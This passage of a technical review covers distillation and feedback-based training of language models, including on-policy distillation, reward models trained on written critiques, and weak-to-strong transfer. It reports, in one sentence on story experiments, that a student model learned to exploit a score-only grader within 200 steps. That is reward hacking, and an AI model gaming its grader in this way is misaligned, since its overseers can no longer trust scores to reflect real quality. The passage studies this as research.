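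Self-distillation from feedback needs no access to another model's probabilities, so the critic can be a person, a closed model or a program. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) gives test cases, compiler errors and reference answers as examples of feedback. A developer could also have the model revise its answer in response to criticism, then train it to produce the revised answer on the first attempt, as in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that correcting the student's own answers worked substantially better than training on answers written with access to the feedback.

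*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that an ideal update towards a teacher with a higher average reward can fail to improve the student. Suppose the student reaches the correct answer, 571, by one method on 30 per cent of attempts and by another on 30 per cent, and answers 243 on the rest. With feedback, it uses the first method 69 per cent of the time and the second 1 per cent, and answers 243 on the other 30 per cent, so feedback raises its accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent. But training on the loss above lowers the second method's probability most, and at first some of that probability goes to 243, so the student's accuracy falls before it rises. The paper's remedy, DistIL, averages over the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's, which in this example improves accuracy from the first step.

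The critic can be weaker than the student. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion weights, criticise the answers of Phi-4, which has 14 billion. After training on the criticism, Phi-4 scored up to 68.7 per cent on IFEval, compared with 61.6 before. In a second experiment, Qwen3-1.7B criticised a 4-billion-weight Qwen model's answers to difficult science questions from GPQA. Accuracy on 121 test questions rose from 38.2 to 42.7 per cent at the best of ten checkpoints, a gain of about five correct answers, but was only 39.3 per cent at the last checkpoint.

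In these experiments, Jin and colleagues kept a criticism only if the student's revised answer was correct, so a checker also supplied outside information, up to one bit per attempt. They don't compare the result with training on those bits alone.

An experiment without training also suggests that much of the benefit on IFEval comes from simply answering again. Phi-4 solved 77.8 per cent of the tasks at least once in 16 attempts, and 90.8 per cent when it revised each attempt after a criticism. Jin and colleagues then substituted criticisms that had led Phi-4 to change a correct answer to a wrong one, where they could find any, and it still solved 88.0 per cent. On GPQA Diamond, a harder set of science questions, the same substitution removed the whole gain, so the content of the criticism mattered much more there.

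### Using an expert's comments to improve the reward model

Written feedback can also go to the reward model, which then scores the student as usual. Ye and Benton (2026) tested this in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, using tasks with no right answer to check against. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI alignment. A stronger Claude model took the place of the human expert, writing a long assessment of an answer and then a score.

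Training directly on roughly 100,000 of the expert's scores raised the stories by 39 points and the plans by 18. Ye and Benton treated this as the full gain and tried to reach it with fewer assessments. The student's own starting model did the routine grading, and the expert occasionally assessed fresh samples to correct this grader.

| How the routine grader learned from the expert | Share of the full gain for stories | Share of the full gain for research plans |
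|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| A written marking guide in its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer assessments | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on the assessments | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The story experiments also tested a grader trained only on the expert's scores, with as many samples as in the run that recovered the full gain. The student learned to exploit this grader within 200 steps of every update. A grader trained only on the expert's comments did as well as one trained on both comments and scores, and with the smaller sample both recovered about 80 per cent of the gain. A score out of 100 can carry at most 6.7 bits, and some of that was noise, since the expert's repeated scores for the same story typically varied by 4 or 5 points.

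The grader trained on comments also wrote out its reasoning before each score, while the other gave a number immediately, so some of the first grader's robustness may have come from the extra reasoning rather than from the comments. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and their expert was a language model, which is more convenient than a person. The extra information passed only between the expert and the grader, and the student still received one number per story.

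### A teacher's score for every token

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, from October 2025, uses as its reward the gap between the teacher's and the student's log-probabilities for each token the student writes. Averaged over the student's choice of token, this reward is the negative of a KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big]=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)$$

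People call this the reverse KL because it averages over the student's text, whereas SFT averages over the teacher's. Each token's update uses only that token's reward, not the rewards of later tokens.

These rewards can locate a mistake. In one example, a student model with 4 billion weights did careful arithmetic about ice cubes in a frying pan but did not account for melting. The heaviest penalties fell on the tokens that began the misleading phrases. The wrong final answer got no penalty, because it followed predictably from the text before it.

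The company's claim of a 50- to 100-fold saving over outcome rewards comes from an experiment in which it first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath with ordinary rewards for 70 steps, using a rank-128 adapter. The trained model became the teacher, and a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B-Base became the student. Through distillation, the student matched the teacher's score on the AIME competition in under ten steps, which the company describes as 7 to 10 times faster. Distillation also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches, which accounts for the rest of the saving.

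The figure leaves out the training that produced the teacher. The two stages together take slightly more training than reward training alone, so the method saves training only for someone who already has a suitable teacher. The conditions were also close to ideal, because the teacher differed from the student only by a change that fits into an adapter, and reward training had just shown that the student could learn that change.

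Thinking Machines Lab takes the result to mean that reward training spends most of its compute searching for a strategy, which another model can then copy with little compute. In a further experiment that fits this interpretation, the student made 5,120 attempts at one calculus problem, with the teacher scoring every token, and roughly matched the teacher's AIME score. A single problem can't have covered much mathematics, but it was enough for the student to learn the teacher's approach.

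The savings are smaller but still large when the teacher is trained separately. The Qwen team used rewards to raise a model's score on AIME 2024 from 55.0 to 67.6 per cent, which took 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation reached 74.4 per cent in 1,800 GPU hours, again without counting the teacher's training. In its own version, Thinking Machines Lab went from 60 to 70 per cent in about 150 steps. It estimates that SFT would have needed 9 times as much computing if the teacher's solutions already existed, and about 30 times as much otherwise. Both estimates are extrapolations from a run with 400,000 solutions to one with 2 million.

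Training a student on a teacher's probabilities requires access to them, and *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that they are often unavailable for strong models. The teacher, usually the larger model, also has to keep running throughout training, according to *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026). The student also learns whatever else is in the teacher's probabilities, as Askin and colleagues found with teachers that gave harmful answers.

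Even this much feedback conveys few new facts, because the teacher scores only what the student writes. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on the company's internal documents, mixed with some chat data. Accuracy on questions about the documents rose from 18 to 36 per cent, but the IFEval score fell from 85 to 79. On-policy distillation, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, then raised the IFEval score to 83. Accuracy on the documents also rose, to 41 per cent. This teacher had never seen the documents, so the second stage must have helped the model use what it had already learned.

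### Passing reward training on to a stronger model

A student model that already outperforms its teacher has little to gain from matching it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) used on-policy distillation to train R1-Distill-7B, which scored 56.7 per cent on AIME 2024, to match JustRL-1.5B, a reward-trained model that scored 51.3 per cent. The student's score fell to about 50 per cent.

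Their alternative, Direct-OPD, compares the small model with its own earlier version. With $\pi_0$ for the small model before reward training and $\pi_1$ for the same model afterwards, the student's reward for token $y_t$ is

$$r_t=\log\pi_1(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Any weakness that the two versions share cancels out. The ideal student is its own starting model, reweighted by a power of $\pi_1/\pi_0$. This is the same formula that explains how DPO on answers from two weak models can improve a stronger one. The small model's score had risen from 28.5 to 51.3 per cent during its reward training, and the difference between its two versions improved all three students:

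| Student | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% | 58.3% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5% | 77.6% |

A second pair of small models, from a different training pipeline, gave gains of 10.7 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 4.9 for R1-Distill-7B.

Everything the small model learned from the checker came through one reward per answer, so here, too, a reward for every token doesn't mean a lot of new information came from outside.

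The transfer took about 4 hours on 8 GPUs. In one comparison, Feng and colleagues also counted the time spent training the small model. Training a 1.5-billion-weight model on rewards took about 160 hours on 32 GPUs, while training R1-Distill-7B directly took about 320. The route through the small model therefore took about half the time, and it gave better results for the same number of reward-training steps.

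The token rewards are reliable only on text that the small model predicts well. In one test, training on answers of up to 6,000 tokens gave an average AIME score of 45.6 per cent, compared with 48.8 for answers cut off at 2,000. Feng and colleagues suspect that late in a long answer, the student produces text that both versions of the small model rate as improbable, where the ratio between their probabilities is large but meaningless. A higher average reward sometimes went with lower accuracy, so they adjust the KL penalty during training to keep the average reward near zero. The theory behind the method also assumes that the small model is fully optimised for its reward. A follow-up, *Waypoint-OPD* (2026), avoids this assumption. Direct-OPD needs token probabilities from both versions of the small model, which rules out most closed models.

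### Whether denser feedback teaches more

Gernitis tested three kinds of reward with the same student, problems and algorithm, and the rewards that carried more bits produced smaller gains on MATH. Averaged over all adapter sizes, one reward per answer added about 14.5 points, step scores added 10.5 before the collapse, and a teacher's token scores added 5.5. The student had plenty of room to learn from its teacher. In answers Gernitis sampled before training, the teacher solved 64 per cent of a similar set of problems and the student solved 30 per cent.

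This is a course project with one small student and 100 test problems, so each score is uncertain by about 5 points. The design also put the teacher at a disadvantage. Its solutions averaged about 3,200 tokens, but the student had to stop at 1,536, so a student imitating the teacher tended to run out of space. Accuracy under the token scores was still rising when training ended. The result shows that when correct answers are the goal, thousands of numbers about how a teacher would write can help less than one bit about whether the answer is right, but it doesn't show that dense feedback is worse in general.

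Thinking Machines Lab found the reverse with a teacher made from the student's own starting model. Token scores on long answers can hold thousands of times as much information as one reward per answer, but in that case they cut the number of training steps only about tenfold. Ye and Benton's comparison is the best evidence that added bits can help, because the same expert supplied the words and the scores. Most of the other comparisons changed the teacher or the amount of its text along with the density of the feedback.

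The evidence doesn't support the prediction about adapter size either. In Gernitis's experiment, a rank-1 adapter did as well as full training however dense the reward was, but the runs were too short to fill even that adapter. The runs were also noisy. With one reward per answer, a rank-4 adapter scored 8 points lower than the rank-1 adapter, which a shortage of capacity can't explain.

Thinking Machines Lab trained an adapter at a scale where its capacity could matter. A rank-32 adapter on an 8-billion-weight model can store about 200 million bits, at 2 bits per number. The 400,000 written solutions used for SFT contain about twice that, counting one bit per token and only 1,000 tokens per solution. After SFT, the adapter trailed full training by 13 per cent. The teacher then scored every token of roughly 300,000 of the student's own answers, and the gap shrank to 6 per cent. It should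 have grown if the adapter had needed to store a bit from each score, so most of the scores must have repeated the same few corrections.
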